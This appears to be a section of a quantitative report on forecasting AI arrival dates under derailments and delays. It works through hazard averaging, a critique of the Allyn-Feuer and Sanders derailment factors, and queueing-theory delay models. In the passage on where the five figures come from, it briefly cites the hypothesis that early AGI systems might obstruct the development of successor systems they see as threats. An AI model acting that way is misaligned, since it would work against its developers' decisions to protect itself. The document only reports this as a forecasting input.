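When a modeller can't choose between two values of L, the correct calculation finds the ceiling for each value and then averages the ceilings. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 4% a year. The ceilings are 100% and 65.0%, which average 82.5%, so the no-arrival probability is 17.5%. Averaging the hazards instead gives 2% a year, which overstates the no-arrival probability at 20.3%.

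Averaging the rate first overstates the loss because a future can be derailed only once. In a future that needs 40 years of work, a 4% hazard leaves a 20% chance of survival. The average over the two cases is 60%, whereas a steady 2% would leave only 45%. Raising the hazard from 2% to 4% a year reduces survival less than raising it from 0% to 2%, since much of the added risk falls in years when the work would already have stopped. For the same reason, putting the mean of X, 12 years, into exp(−Lx) overstates the loss, giving a no-arrival probability of 21.3%.

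Like an uncertain hazard of arrival, an uncertain hazard of derailment appears to fall over time. If we count only derailments, the average hazard among futures not yet derailed falls from 2% a year at the start to 1.2% after 20 years and 0.7% after 40. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) applies this idea from Vaupel and Yashin (1985) to the fall in mortality during childhood. It points out that survival figures for a whole population can't distinguish this process from one in which each individual's risk really declines.

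The same averaging works for a continuous range of rates. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou about rewards that may be lost before they are collected, such as an animal's store of food. If the hazard rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt), which falls much more slowly at long delays than the exponential curve for a known rate. With k at 2% a year, the chance of surviving 50 years is 50%, compared with 37% for a known rate of 2%. The no-arrival probability in the running example is then 18.0%.

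All this applies to a rate that is unknown but persistent. If the rate instead varied randomly and independently from year to year, good and bad years would largely even out within each future, and using the average rate would be nearly right.

### Setting the rate

L covers only events that end the work for good. For each kind of event, the modeller multiplies its yearly frequency by the chance that it is permanent, then adds up the results. Leaving out the chance of permanence can make L a hundred times too large.

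There have been about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years, according to *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours. Taken naively, that is a 2% chance a year. The group warns that the risk isn't really constant, and it puts the chance of a great-power war in roughly the next 30 years at one in three, which works out at about 1.3% a year. Its estimate for an existential catastrophe caused directly by war is far lower, between 0.05% and 2% over the next century.

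*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts a probability p over n years into a yearly one with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). For the upper estimate of 2% over a century, this gives 0.02% a year. At two wars per century, that rate implies that about one war in a hundred causes permanent derailment. In the running example, setting L to 0.02% gives a no-arrival probability of about 0.2%. Setting L to the frequency of war would give 20.3%.

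Forecasts of other disasters show a similar gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises a 2022 tournament in which the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Over 78 years, the experts' figures imply yearly rates of 0.29% and 0.08%. In the running example, the experts' catastrophe rate would stop only 3.3% of futures even if every catastrophe were permanent, and their extinction rate would stop 0.9%. These figures are too high for L because they include disasters caused by AI itself, many of which would follow the milestone instead of preventing it.

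In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use "derailment" to mean shocks that delay AI until a few years past a deadline, so their probabilities can't be used as L.

### The objection that few shocks are permanent

These numbers support the main objection to the model, which is that it assumes wars and pandemics permanently stop progress when nearly all of them only delay it. Research resumed after both world wars. Neither history nor the forecasts support setting L at 2% on account of war and disease.

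One reply is that a recovery can be too slow to matter. In a draft from 2019–2020, Luisa Rodriguez estimated a 97% to 99.99% chance that humanity would eventually regain its technology after a collapse to hunting and gathering. Her best-case guess for the time needed was 100 to 3,700 years. She has since marked the draft as out of date and now thinks lasting stagnation somewhat more likely. In a forecast that ends in 2100, a recovery that takes 500 years is equivalent to no recovery, so the modeller can count it in L. The "ceiling" is then a plateau that lasts for centuries, and the true no-arrival probability is smaller. But counting slow recoveries doesn't raise L by much, since collapses on that scale would be rare.

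Political decisions are harder to dismiss, because a ban could end AI research without destroying anything else, and the estimates for war and extinction don't measure that risk. Suppose the chance of a worldwide ban is 3% a year and one ban in ten is never lifted. L is then 0.3% a year, the no-arrival probability in the running example is 3.5%, and the median moves by about two months. For L to reach 2% a year with the same share of permanent bans, the chance of a ban would have to be 20% a year.

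History provides little evidence about the share of bans that would last. AI research has continued for about seventy years without a permanent stop, but there would have been a 25% chance of that even with a 2% yearly hazard, and for most of those years no government had reason to consider a ban. A modeller who wants a high L therefore has to explain what political forces would keep a ban in place for generations while the technology needed to break it became cheaper.

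## Multiplying the chances of avoiding each derailment by a deadline

The most explicit published estimate of how interruptions affect AI timelines implies a combined risk of about 5% a year, far more than the evidence on lasting stops supports. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the estimate in 2023 for an essay contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and concluded that "transformative AGI" had a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043. The yearly risk is so high because they count every interruption that makes AI miss that deadline, including those that end after a few years.

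They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and is already in large-scale use. They list ten conditions for this, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones are met, and multiply the probabilities. Five conditions are technical: suitable algorithms (60%), a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), a running cost below $25 per hour for one worker's equivalent (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and enough chips and electricity (46%). The product of these probabilities is 1.06%. The other five conditions are avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), by AI systems themselves (90%), by war (70%), by pandemics (90%) and by a severe depression (95%). Their probabilities multiply to 37.7%, which reduces the overall estimate from 1.06% to 0.40%.

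Few people would start a forecast from the 2023 technical estimates today. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, though that milestone is much easier to reach than transformative AGI because it needs no robots. The five interruption factors are still worth studying, because forecasters rarely put a separate number on each danger.

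In this report's terms, the technical product is F_X, the probability that uninterrupted work reaches the milestone by the deadline. Sanders confirmed this reading when a critic asked what the early factors meant. The product of all ten factors is F_T, the probability of reaching the milestone by the deadline with interruptions included. The 37.7% is therefore the ratio F_T/F_X at one date, the start of 2043.

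### Where the five figures come from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite precedents for derailment by regulation but don't calculate its probability. Societies have held back nuclear power since the 1970s, human cloning since the 1990s and the editing of inherited human genes since about 2017. The authors expect public anxiety about AI to grow but think AI's economic benefits will probably prevail, and they "guess" a 70% chance that people won't stall it. Their 90% chance of avoiding delay by AI systems is also a guess. It allows for the possibility that early, expensive AGI systems will warn people to slow down or obstruct the development of successors they see as a threat.

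The authors give more support for their war estimate. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war pushes the milestone past the deadline at 75%, which gives a 30% chance that war derails the milestone. Their main worry is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories made 92% of the world's most advanced chips in 2019. Six superforecasters had given a median chance of 14% that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. Assuming a constant risk, the authors extended this to 1 − 0.86³, or 36%, over fifteen years. After considering other forecasts, they leaned towards about 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They settled on 40% overall because they think a country close to AGI would frighten its rivals into acting.

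For natural pandemics, they start from a risk of about 1% a year of something like the 1918 influenza, which gives 18% over twenty years. They put the chance that a natural pandemic causes a miss at 5%, which implies that a little over a quarter of such pandemics would cause one. For engineered pandemics, the forecasts they collected suggested 2% to 6%, and they chose 5%. Multiplying the two 95% chances of avoiding a miss gives the 90% in their list.

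Regulation and war lower the five-factor product most, since those two factors alone multiply to 49%. The two figures influence the result equally, although the authors researched one at length and guessed the other. Raising the regulation factor from 70% to 90% would lift the product from 37.7% to 48.5%.

### Converting a deadline probability into a yearly rate

Rearranging the constant-hazard formula q = exp(−rn), where q is the chance of avoiding an event for n years, gives the yearly rate

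r = −ln(q)/n.

The paper was published in June 2023, about 19.5 years before the start of 2043. Over that period, the five factors together give a hazard rate of −ln(0.377)/19.5, or 5.0% a year. The rates for the separate dangers add up to this total because the logarithm turns a product into a sum.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that at least one of five "once a century" events has about a 63% chance of happening within twenty years. Their own factors imply a 62% chance of derailment, so they have in effect assumed five independent once-a-century disasters, any one of which would certainly make AI miss the deadline.

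The implied annual rate also depends on n, the number of years of exposure to interruptions. The authors expect that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will probably arrive in the last five years, and an interruption after arrival can't derail it. If work is exposed for 17 years on average, the same 37.7% chance of avoiding every derailment implies a hazard rate of 5.7% a year.

The authors' own estimates for 2100 show why the 5% doesn't work for other dates. The fourth column below carries each rate forward to the start of 2100, 76.5 years after publication, and the last column gives the factors the authors chose for that date.

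| Danger | Avoided by 2043 | Implied rate, per year | Avoided by 2100 at that rate | Avoided by 2100, authors' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 1.8% | 24.7% | 90% |
| Delay by AI systems | 90% | 0.5% | 66.1% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 1.8% | 24.7% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 0.5% | 66.1% | 95% |
| Depression | 95% | 0.3% | 81.8% | 98% |
| All five | 37.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 71.6% |

With their factors for 2100, the authors put transformative AGI at 41% by then. The carried-forward rate would have made it 1.2%.

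If derailments were permanent, the last column could not be higher than the second, because a later deadline only adds worlds where AGI takes longer to develop, and those are exposed to derailment for longer. This is true whether the hazard of derailment is constant or changes over time. The paper's factors rise because its derailments can be temporary. It explains that a war, pandemic or depression could delay AGI by decades and still leave time for it to arrive before 2100.

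### The depression estimate as a hidden delay

The depression factor shows most clearly how the calculation accounts for delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat the Great Depression as the only slump in about 200 years of US history that slowed technology. Applications for US utility patents fell by over 40% and didn't return to their earlier peak until the 1960s. One event in 200 years is 0.5% a year, or roughly 10% over twenty years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline, so the chance of derailment is 5%.

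The 10% is the frequency of an event, so a modeller can convert it to any other period. The 50% is harder to reuse because it depends on how long a depression delays the project, when it strikes and how much time the project has to spare. Suppose that in the worlds on track for 2043, uninterrupted arrival is equally likely at any date from the start of 2038 to the end of 2042. A depression before 2038 that delays arrival by 2.5 years would make half of those worlds miss the deadline. The figure would also be 50% if half of all depressions delayed arrival by twenty years and the rest caused no delay.

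These two assumptions give the same result for 2043 but different results for 2050. If every depression delays the milestone by 2.5 years, all of the affected worlds reach it by the middle of 2045, before a 2050 deadline. If half of depressions delay it by twenty years, half of the affected worlds still miss that deadline. The 50% is consistent with both assumptions, so a modeller can't apply the published factor to 2050 without a distribution for the length of the delay.

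The paper's estimate for 2100 confirms that it treats depressions as delays. At 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one depression before 2100 is 32%, but the paper gives only a 2% chance that a depression prevents arrival by then. On those figures, about one depression in sixteen prevents arrival by 2100, compared with one in two for the 2043 deadline.

The factors also depend on how fast the uninterrupted work is. The authors advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment risks substantially. In the running example, the probability of uninterrupted arrival within 19.5 years is 83.5%, and multiplying by 37.7% gives 31.5%. But this applies the same reduction to a world that finishes in year 3 as to one that finishes in year 19. Half of the example's worlds finish within about ten years, so they are exposed to derailment for much less than the full period.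 With a hazard of 5% a year that applies only until arrival, the chance of arrival by the same date would be 54.6%, even if every derailment were permanent.

### Shocks that come together

In the public discussion of the paper, one critic objected that wars, recessions and other shocks cause each other, so multiplying the separate chances of avoiding them counts some of the same risk several times. The First World War, for example, contributed to the Great Depression, which contributed to the Second World War. Sanders replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past hundred years looked fairly independent to him, and that he and Allyn-Feuer had tried to estimate each probability assuming the other shocks don't occur.

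If the forecasters succeeded in conditioning each estimate on avoiding the earlier derailments, multiplying the estimates is correct even if the derailments are correlated. The chance of avoiding both A and B equals the chance of avoiding A times the chance of avoiding B given that A doesn't happen. Correlation causes an error only when a forecaster uses the unconditional chance of avoiding B instead.

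An example shows the size of that error. In the paper, regulation and war each have a 30% chance of causing a missed deadline, and alarm about AI could make both more likely. Suppose that in half of all worlds AI progress alarms governments, and each danger then has a 50% chance of causing a missed deadline. In the other half, each has a 10% chance. Within each half, the two dangers are independent.

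- The average chance of a miss is still 30% for each danger, so simple multiplication gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% for avoiding both.
- In the alarmed worlds the chance of avoiding both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and in the calm worlds it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.
- The true chance of avoiding both is the average of 25% and 81%, which is 53%.

The chance of avoiding both derailments rises because the derailments are concentrated in fewer worlds, and a world with both counts as only one missed deadline. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer. The chance of avoiding derailing regulation is 70%, and the chance of avoiding a derailing war in worlds without such regulation is 75.7%, so the chance of avoiding both is 0.7 × 0.757, or 53%.

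There is little evidence that the paper conditioned its depression estimate properly. Its 0.5% a year is the historical frequency, with no visible reduction for the absence of wars and pandemics or for the investment boom that would probably accompany rapid progress in AI. Another critic thought only one financial crisis in ten would derail AGI in such a world. That would raise the depression factor to 99%, but the five-factor product would rise only from 37.7% to 39.3%.

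The war estimate has a larger problem of this kind. A critic pointed out that it relies on Taiwan's present dominance in chips, even though an earlier factor assumes that the world massively expands chip production. With many more factories, some of them presumably elsewhere, an invasion of Taiwan would do less damage. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimated war risk might therefore be too high.

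The headline probability nevertheless stays tiny however the derailments are correlated. If the five factors are unconditional probabilities, the chance of avoiding all five derailments can't exceed the chance of avoiding the likeliest one, which is 70%. It reaches 70% if regulation and war derail the same worlds and the smaller dangers derail only those worlds. It falls to 15% if no two dangers ever derail the same world. Applied to a technical product of 1.06%, these limits give between 0.16% and 0.74%. For a forecast in which uninterrupted arrival by the deadline is nearly certain, they would give between about 15% and 70%, so the modeller would need to think hard about correlation.

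### One estimate for all delays

The critic who raised the chain of wars and slumps suggested pooling all the delays into one estimate. Sanders doubted that this would help, because a forecaster would still have to look up the rates of wars and pandemics separately before combining them, and the result would be harder to interpret. He has a point about the inputs, since separate estimates let readers replace the ones they disagree with, as the critics of the war and depression factors did.

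Pooling does help at the next step, when the modeller compares the total time lost with the deadline. Another critic argued that most of the listed shocks make AGI harder to build by 2043 but not impossible, so the model should add their effects together. Sanders answered that the factors already exclude wars and pandemics too mild to delay AGI past 2043. That answer covers a mild shock that comes alone, but two mild shocks together can still cause AGI to miss the deadline.

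Suppose a project has three years to spare, and a war and a depression each have a 20% chance of striking and would each delay it by two years. Neither delay alone would make it miss its deadline, so a forecaster who considers them one at a time gives each a factor of 100%. If they are independent, there is a 4% chance that both strike and delay the project by four years, so the true chance of meeting the deadline is 96%. If they tend to occur together and there is a 10% chance that both strike, the chance of meeting the deadline falls to 90%.

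Correlation between shocks raises the chance of meeting the deadline when any single shock is enough to cause a miss, as in the example of regulation and war, and lowers that chance when only a combination is enough, as here. A simulation handles both cases if it draws all the shocks within the same history, adds up the lost time into one pooled delay and checks the deadline once at the end. The modeller can still set separate frequencies for war, pandemics and depression.

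### Shocks that speed up progress

Another objection is that all five factors can only lower the probability. If a depression can push AGI past 2043, an investment boom might bring it forward. One critic proposed a symmetric model with three possible accelerations: an international race, scientific breakthroughs from an early and expensive superintelligence, and an investment boom. Each had a 5% chance of getting an otherwise late world to AGI by 2043, so the chance of at least one doing so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

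The new total combines two groups of worlds. About 1.06% of worlds are on track without any acceleration, and 37.7% of these escape derailment. The other 98.94% would be late, but accelerations bring 14.3% of them in on time. The total is about 14%, more than thirty times the paper's figure. If each acceleration has a 1% chance, the total is still about 3%. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer hadn't explicitly given such scenarios any probability and that it was "very reasonable" to do so.

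The critic also saw that the argument is weak if the technical estimates are right. Most scenarios that miss the 2043 deadline would then miss it by decades, so speeding up progress by a few years wouldn't be enough. Giving them a 5% chance of meeting the deadline therefore requires events much more powerful than the depression that makes a nearly finished project late.

The dispute matters so much here because the technical product is tiny, which means almost every world would miss the deadline without an acceleration. In the running example, by contrast, only 16.5% of worlds miss the 19.5-year deadline without interruptions, so the same three accelerations could add at most 2.4 percentage points to the chance of meeting it.

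Forecasts can also double count accelerations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already allowed for some unusually fast growth when they estimated their technical factors. For example, they gave a 5% chance to chip production expanding by 85% a year for fifteen years. A separate adjustment for an investment boom should therefore add only the growth beyond what those factors already include.

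## A random delay added to the arrival date

To add up the lost time and check the deadline only once, at the end, the modeller needs a distribution for the time lost, which a delay model supplies. The model keeps the frequency of interruptions separate from their length, so the modeller can change the deadline without estimating everything again.

### One possible delay

The simplest version allows for a single delay of D years, which happens with probability p:

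T = X with probability 1 − p, and T = X + D with probability p.

T is a mixture, so its cumulative probability is the weighted average of the two cases:

F_T(t) = (1 − p) P(X ≤ t) + p P(X + D ≤ t).

The same formula can be written as F_X(t) − p × P(X ≤ t and X + D > t). The subtracted term is the probability that the milestone would have arrived by time t but misses that date because of the delay.

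In the running example, let p be 20.3%, the share of worlds that a 2% yearly risk of derailment would have stopped for good. Let D follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 years, independent of X. Integrating over X gives

P(X ≤ t and X + D > t) = 25 × [exp(−t/5) − (1 − t/30) exp(−t/6)].

This is 23.5% at year 10, and 20.3% of that is 4.8 percentage points, so the chance of arrival within 10 years falls from 49.6% to 44.9%. At year 20 the delay lowers the chance by only 3.3 points, from 84.5% to 81.3%. If the same shocks had been permanent, it would have fallen to 70.7%.

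The median moves from 10.1 to 11.0 years and the 90th percentile from 23.3 to 25.1. A modeller can estimate the change in the median without solving the full equation. At the old median m, the delay has lowered the cumulative probability from 50% to 50% minus p × P(X ≤ m and X + D > m). The curve has to regain that loss, and near m it climbs at a rate of about f(m) per year, so

shift in the median ≈ p × P(X ≤ m and X + D > m) / f(m).

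Here the estimated shift is 0.203 × 0.236 / 0.0522, or 0.92 years. The approximation works for small shifts. If the delay occurred in every world, the approximation would give a shift of 4.5 years, but the true shift would be 5.1 years.

The formula also shows that a delay moves the median only if it pushes arrival from before m to after m. If delays occurred only in the slower half of worlds, the median would stay at 10.1 years however long the delays lasted. If they all occurred in the faster half, perhaps because rapid progress alarms governments, the median would shift roughly twice as far as with independent delays.

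### Why medians do not add

Adding the average delay to the mean arrival time gives the correct new mean. In the example, the average delay is 20.3% of 5 years, or 1.0 year, so the mean rises from 12.0 to 13.0 years. Medians can't be added this way. About four worlds in five have no delay, so the median delay is zero, and adding it to the technical model's median of 10.1 years would wrongly leave the forecast unchanged.

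Adding the medians also gives the wrong answer when every world has a delay. An exponential delay with a mean of 5 years has a median of 3.5. Adding this to the median of X, 10.1, gives 13.6 years, but the median of X + D is 15.1. Both distributions have long right tails, so a large value of either one can make the total late. A small value can't reduce the total as much, because neither can fall below zero.

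A simulation avoids the problem by drawing X and D separately in each run, adding them, and taking the median of the totals. A reader who has only the published medians can't calculate that median, because it depends on the shapes of both distributions and on whether long delays tend to occur when AI progress is slow.

### Shocks that recur while work continues

A single delay with a fixed probability doesn't account for slow worlds being exposed to shocks for longer. Suppose instead that shocks occur at a rate of 2% a year while work continues, and that each shock halts work for 5 years on average. The share of worlds with at least one shock is again 20.3%, but slow worlds now have more of the shocks, and some have several.

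Queueing theorists worked on the same problem in the early 1960s, for service stations that break down while serving a customer. The founding paper is Gaver's *A waiting line with interrupted service, including priorities* (1962). Gaver's central quantity was the *completion time*, which Nicola (1984), in *A Single Server Queue with Mixed Types of Interruptions*, defines as the time from the start of one customer's service until the next customer's service can begin, including all breakdowns. For a timeline, the customer's job is the technical work, X is its uninterrupted length, and T is the completion time.

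The effect of a breakdown depends on how much of the work is lost. *Completion times of jobs on two-state service processes and their asymptotic behavior* (Baykal-Gürsoy, Figueroa-Candia and Duan, 2025) describes Gaver's possibilities, in which the server may resume the job where it stopped, replace it with a different job of the same general kind, or restart the same job from the beginning.

Nicola's analysis gives a quick way to calculate the mean in all of these cases. Shocks occur only during work, at an average rate of 0.02 per year of work, and each shock adds 5 years. Each year of work therefore brings 0.1 years of waiting on average, so the mean of T is 1.1 times the mean number of years worked, and the cases differ only in how much work the project has to do.

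*If work resumes where it stopped*, an interruption only adds waiting time. The project needs 12 years of work on average, and the mean arrival time is 12 × 1.1 = 13.2 years.

*If work restarts with a fresh draw*, the project gets a new, independent value of X. *Optimal Time to Repair a Broken Server* (Federgruen and So, 1989) describes the completion time as a series of attempts separated by repairs, where the number of attempts follows a geometric distribution. An attempt succeeds if it finishes before a shock. In the running example, this happens with probability E[exp(−0.02X)], or 79.7%, the same as the ceiling when shocks were permanent. The project therefore needs 1/0.797 = 1.254 attempts on average.

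An attempt ends at its first shock, so its average number of shocks equals its chance of failure, 0.203. Shocks occur at a rate of 0.02 per year of work, so the average attempt lasts 0.203/0.02 = 10.1 years. Multiplying by 1.254 attempts gives 12.7 years of work, and multiplying that by 1.1 gives a mean arrival time of 14.0 years.

*If the same work must be redone*, a long project remains long at every attempt. Ramakrishna, Peng and Scully (2026), in *Priority Scheduling in the M/G/1 with Preemption Overhead*, derive this case by applying the fresh-draw result to a job of fixed length and then averaging over all lengths. For a fixed length x, the chance that an attempt succeeds is exp(−0.02x), and the same steps as before give 50 × [exp(0.02x) − 1] years of work. In the running example, the average of exp(0.02X) is 1/0.88², or 1.291. The project therefore takes 14.6 years of work on average,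 and the mean arrival time is 16.0 years.

A fresh draw adds less delay than redoing the same work because shocks are more likely to interrupt long attempts, and drawing again replaces them with attempts of typical length. If X were exactly 12 years in every world, a new draw would make no difference, and both rules would give 14.9 years.

The differences between the rules grow quickly with the frequency of shocks:

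| What survives a shock | Mean arrival, shocks at 2% a year | Mean arrival, shocks at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of the work | 13.2 years | 18.0 years |
| Nothing; the next attempt is a fresh draw | 14.0 years | 23.4 years |
| Nothing; the same work must be redone | 16.0 years | 78.8 years |

When shocks occur at a rate of 2% a year and work resumes after each one, the median arrival time is 10.7 years, earlier than the 11.0 years with a single possible delay. The mean and the 90th percentile are both later, with the 90th percentile at 26.4 years instead of 25.1. Recurring shocks fall mostly on slow worlds, where AI would have arrived after the median anyway.

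These figures assume that no new shock strikes during a pause. *Some Queuing Problems with the Service Station Subject to Breakdown* (Avi-Itzhak and Naor, 1963) has separate models for breakdowns that occur only during service and breakdowns that can occur at any time. For AI, a war could begin during a ban. If shocks continued at 2% a year during pauses and each added 5 years, the mean in the resume case would be 12/(1 − 0.1), or 13.3 years instead of 13.2. At 10% a year the difference would matter, with a mean of 24 years instead of 18.

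### What an interruption would destroy

Resuming is the natural assumption for a moratorium on AI research, because papers, code, trained models and most chips would survive it, although some researchers would leave the field. A fresh draw suits a shock that breaks up the leading research teams, if their successors try a different approach. Redoing the same work suits a war that destroys chip factories, if research has to wait for them to be rebuilt, but even then the published science would remain. A total loss of progress is hard to imagine without a collapse of civilisation, so the 16.0 years is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

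Partial losses lie in between. Engineers limit the damage from computer failures by saving a program's state at intervals, a practice called *checkpointing*, and Nicola applied his results to databases that do this. In the running example, the end of the first stage is a natural checkpoint. If a shock destroys only the progress in the current stage, and that stage must be redone exactly, the mean is 15.0 years instead of 16.0.

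If the interrupted stage restarts with a fresh draw, the mean falls to 13.2 years, the same as if nothing had been lost. Federgruen and So note that when a job's length follows an exponential distribution, it makes no difference whether the job can be resumed after an interruption. Such a job has the same expected time left however long it has already run, so there is no progress to lose. This is true of each stage in the running example, but not of the two stages combined.

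Nicola also allowed several kinds of interruption to affect the same job, which suits a forecast that includes both moratoriums and wars. If three-quarters of the shocks only pause the work and one-quarter force the project to start over, with a total rate of 2% a year and an average length of 5 years, the mean is 13.8 years. A modeller can therefore include a small risk of severe damage without assuming that every shock forces a restart.

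Redoing the same work delays worlds that need more work by a larger proportion, which the mean doesn't show. The expected arrival time is 3.6 years for a world that needs 3.2 years of work, about 33 years for one that needs 23.3, and about 95 years for one that needs 50. Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2007), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, prove that under this rule the completion time always has a heavy tail if there is no upper limit on the length of the job. A *heavy tail* falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so extremely late dates keep a noticeable probability.

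If the tail of the job length falls exponentially at rate a and shocks occur at a constant rate b, the chance that the completion time exceeds t falls roughly as t to the power −a/b. In the running example, a is 1/6 per year. With shocks at 2% a year, a/b is 8.3 and each doubling of t divides the remaining probability by about 300, so the heavy tail hardly matters. With shocks at 10% a year, a/b is 1.7 and each doubling divides it by only about three. The variance is then infinite, and a simulated average will be unstable because a few extremely slow runs can shift it substantially. Once the shock rate reaches 1/6 per year, the mean is also infinite, even though every world eventually reaches the milestone.

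### Progress that slows instead of stopping

An interruption may also leave research running at a reduced rate. Suppose that from date s onward, progress runs at a fraction r of its previous speed. A world with X ≤ s isn't affected. In any other world, the X − s years of work that remain at date s take 1/r times as long, so

T = s + (X − s)/r.

By a date t after s, the world has done s years' worth of work at full speed and r × (t − s) years' worth at the reduced speed, so the cumulative probability of arrival is F_T(t) = F_X(s + r(t − s)). The slowdown keeps the worlds in the same order, so putting any percentile of X, including the median, into the formula for T gives the same percentile of T. This doesn't work for a random delay, which can put a fast world behind a slow one.

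For example, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast that computing power would grow half as fast from 2029. They made the forecast alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate its own research in 2027. They attributed half of AI progress in 2024 to computing power and half to better algorithms. If that split still holds and algorithms keep improving at the old pace, halving the growth of computing power gives r = 0.75.

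Lifland and Jurkovic also expected the number of human researchers to grow more slowly from about 2028, and modelled this as a halving of human-driven progress. AI systems that do part of the research would reduce this slowdown, but it is unclear by how much. Halving the human contribution halves total progress if AI multiplies what people achieve, but shrinks only the human part if AI's contribution is added to theirs. They took the geometric mean of the two results. For example, when people and AI together make progress at three times the human rate, the first assumption gives 1.5 and the second 2.5. The geometric mean is 1.94, so research runs at 65% of its former speed instead of 50%.

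Now let the slowdown in the running example begin in year 4:

| | No slowdown | r = 0.75 from year 4 | r = 0.5 from year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 3.2 years | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| Median | 10.1 years | 12.1 years | 16.1 years |
| 90th percentile | 23.3 years | 29.8 years | 42.7 years |
| Arrival within 20 years | 84.5% | 74.5% | 59.4% |

The effect on a published median therefore depends on whether the median falls before or after the slowdown begins. In May 2025 Lifland revised the schedules for computing power and research staff. The model based on the length of tasks that AI can complete then had a median between 2027 and early 2029, and neither revision changed it. The other model had a median between late 2028 and early 2030, and the revisions added two and four months to it. These schedules mainly affect the cases in which the milestone comes late, so changes in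 the median understate how much they matter.

Slowdowns can also be temporary and recur at random. Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues study a server that keeps working during interruptions, but more slowly. If each shock in the running example halves the speed of research for 5 years on average, the mean arrival time is 12.5 years, compared with 13.2 if each shock stops research completely. The added time falls by more than half because in some worlds AI arrives during the slow period.

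Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues also warn against calculating the mean completion time at each of the two speeds and averaging the results according to how often the server runs at each speed. This overstates the mean, because the speed can change during a job, so a job that starts slowly may not stay slow. In one of their examples, where the reduced speed is a fifth of the normal one, this method gives 182 time units, but the correct mean is 142.

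### When a long delay looks like no arrival

Exponential delays rarely last many times their mean. If the mean is 5 years, only about one delay in 22,000 lasts more than 50 years. Very long political interruptions may be more common than an exponential distribution implies, because nobody knows how easily a future government could lift a ban.

Suppose that a ban ends at some constant yearly rate, but that the rate is unknown and the modeller gives it an exponential distribution with a mean of 2% a year. This is the averaging that produced the formula 1/(1 + kt) for an uncertain risk of derailment, applied here to the end of the ban. The chance that the ban lasts longer than d years is

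P(D > d) = 50/(50 + d).

Half of all bans last more than 50 years, a third last more than 100, and one in eleven lasts more than 500. The longer a ban has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue, because a long ban is evidence that its yearly rate of ending is low. The median time remaining is 50 years at the start of a ban and 100 years once it has lasted 50.

If 20.3% of worlds in the running example have such a delay, the median arrival time is 12.4 years. The chance of arrival reaches 88.2% by year 50 and 89.5% by year 60, and on a graph that ends there the curve seems to be levelling off at around 90%. A model in which the milestone never arrives in 10.5% of worlds would give the same probability at year 60. By year 100, the delay model would give 92.6% and the other model 89.5%, a difference of only about three percentage points.

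Under the heavy-tailed delay, the probability of arrival still approaches 100% over time, because every ban ends. The mean is infinite in both models, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Observing a ban for a few decades wouldn't help much either, because a permanent ban and one with 100 years left would look the same during that time. Anyone estimating the probability that the milestone *ever* arrives has to decide whether the longest bans end.

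Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues note that, when each restart is a fresh draw, interruptions with heavy-tailed lengths are enough to give the completion time a heavy tail, even if the work itself is short. A more detailed model of the pace of research wouldn't remove that tail from the arrival date.

### How forecasters set the length of a delay

Few published timelines contain an explicit distribution for delays. The blogger Scott Alexander makes one of the clearer attempts in *My AI Opinions*, where he estimates the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this "diffusion gap" is shorter than 3 years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than 10. He attributes much of the probability beyond 3 years, and almost all of it beyond 10, to regulation.

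For comparison, he estimates that regulation delayed Waymo, the driverless taxi company, by only about five years. He also expects AI to start in jobs that need no government approval and build a record there that persuades regulators elsewhere. The Waymo comparison is useful but probably optimistic, because Waymo did get permission. Comparisons with technologies that regulators blocked for decades, such as those Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite, would give much longer estimates of the delay.

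Alexander's two figures, a median gap of 10 years and a 25% chance of a gap under 3 years, don't determine the chance of a very long gap. An exponential distribution with the same median gives a 19% chance of a gap under 3 years, and the heavy-tailed formula 10/(10 + d) gives 23%, slightly closer to his figure. But the exponential gives a 0.1% chance of a gap longer than a century, while the heavy-tailed formula gives 9%. Alexander declines to rely on a 75th percentile because he thinks other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. That is reasonable for his purpose, but anyone who uses his gap as a random delay needs an assumption about how likely very long delays are.

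His estimates also show how medians can mislead. He puts the median date for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 2034, and adding the median gap gives 2044. If the date and the gap were independent, the true median date for AI doing half of those jobs would probably be later, because both distributions are lopsided. But in the scenario he considers most likely, AI does more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. The gap applies only to milestones that depend on the use of AI, so a law that keeps AI out of hospitals doesn't delay an Automated Coder inside an AI company.

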